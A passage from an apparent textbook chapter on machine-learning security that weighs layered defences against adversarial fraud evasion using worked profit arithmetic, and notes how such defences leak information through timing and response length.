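The strongest practical objection to Rando and colleagues is that a company protects a whole system, of which the model is only one part. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that ordinary software is also too complex to understand fully and has subtle, unpredictable faults. It argues that much of what security engineers do to manage these problems can carry over to machine learning.

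On this view, the bank needs only to make fraud a bad investment. Suppose a stolen card costs the thief €20 and the laptop can be resold for €500. If a share p of attempts succeeds, the average profit per attempt is:

profit = p × €500 − €20

The thief breaks even at a success rate of 4%. If the model misses 30% of crafted payments, the thief makes an average profit of €130 per attempt. If a second, independent check misses 10% of what gets past the model, only 3% of attempts succeed and the thief loses an average of €5 per attempt, even though both checks are far from robust.

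This benefit depends on the second check being independent of the first. Because attacks often transfer, a second fraud model that uses the same features may well make the same mistakes. If it misses half of the payments that fool the first, 15% of attempts succeed and the thief again makes a profit of €55. The second check should therefore rely on something the thief didn't account for when crafting the payment, such as a phone call to the cardholder. The phishing detector that still flagged pages with altered logos is a real example.

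Human review adds a check that attackers can't test against in advance. If analysts review a random 1% of approved payments, a thief who makes 50 purchases has about a 40% chance of having at least one reviewed. This gives little protection against a single large theft, but a good deal against fraud that depends on repeated purchases.

Fast retraining shortens the time a successful trick keeps working, but the bank can't retrain against a trick until it discovers the fraud it missed, which may not be until the cardholder complains. Retraining may also protect only against tricks represented in the new training data. When Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on pictures covered with geometric masks, the networks learned to cope with masks of other shapes but not with masks in new colours.

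Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have protected users, but worry that such systems are too complicated and secret for outsiders to test, so a company may feel safer than it is. That is a fair criticism of anyone who claims that a layered system is secure. It matters less to a bank that can count its fraud losses each month, as long as the bank doesn't treat a month of low losses as proof that its system is secure.

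The argument from cost is also much weaker when attempts are nearly free, as when someone tests malware on their own copy of an antivirus program, or when one success is worth a lot of money, as with a face check that guards a large account. In those cases the model's own robustness matters more, and adversarial training may be worth its drawbacks.

### What these defences do for snooping

These defences do almost nothing to prevent output snooping. A robust model's predictions are as readable in an exposed log as any other model's, and their lengths reveal just as much unless the service pads its responses.

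Some of the defences create new leaks. If an analyst has to approve a payment, the answer arrives minutes later than usual, so an on-path observer can tell that the payment looked suspicious without decrypting anything. A smoothed classifier that stops sampling early on clear cases also leaks information through timing, like other models that do less work on easy inputs. Always taking the same number of samples avoids this. Getting a second opinion from another supplier sends the payment details over another connection and into another company's records.

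Measures against snooping do slightly more against evasion, since a thief who can't read the logs can't use them to train a surrogate.
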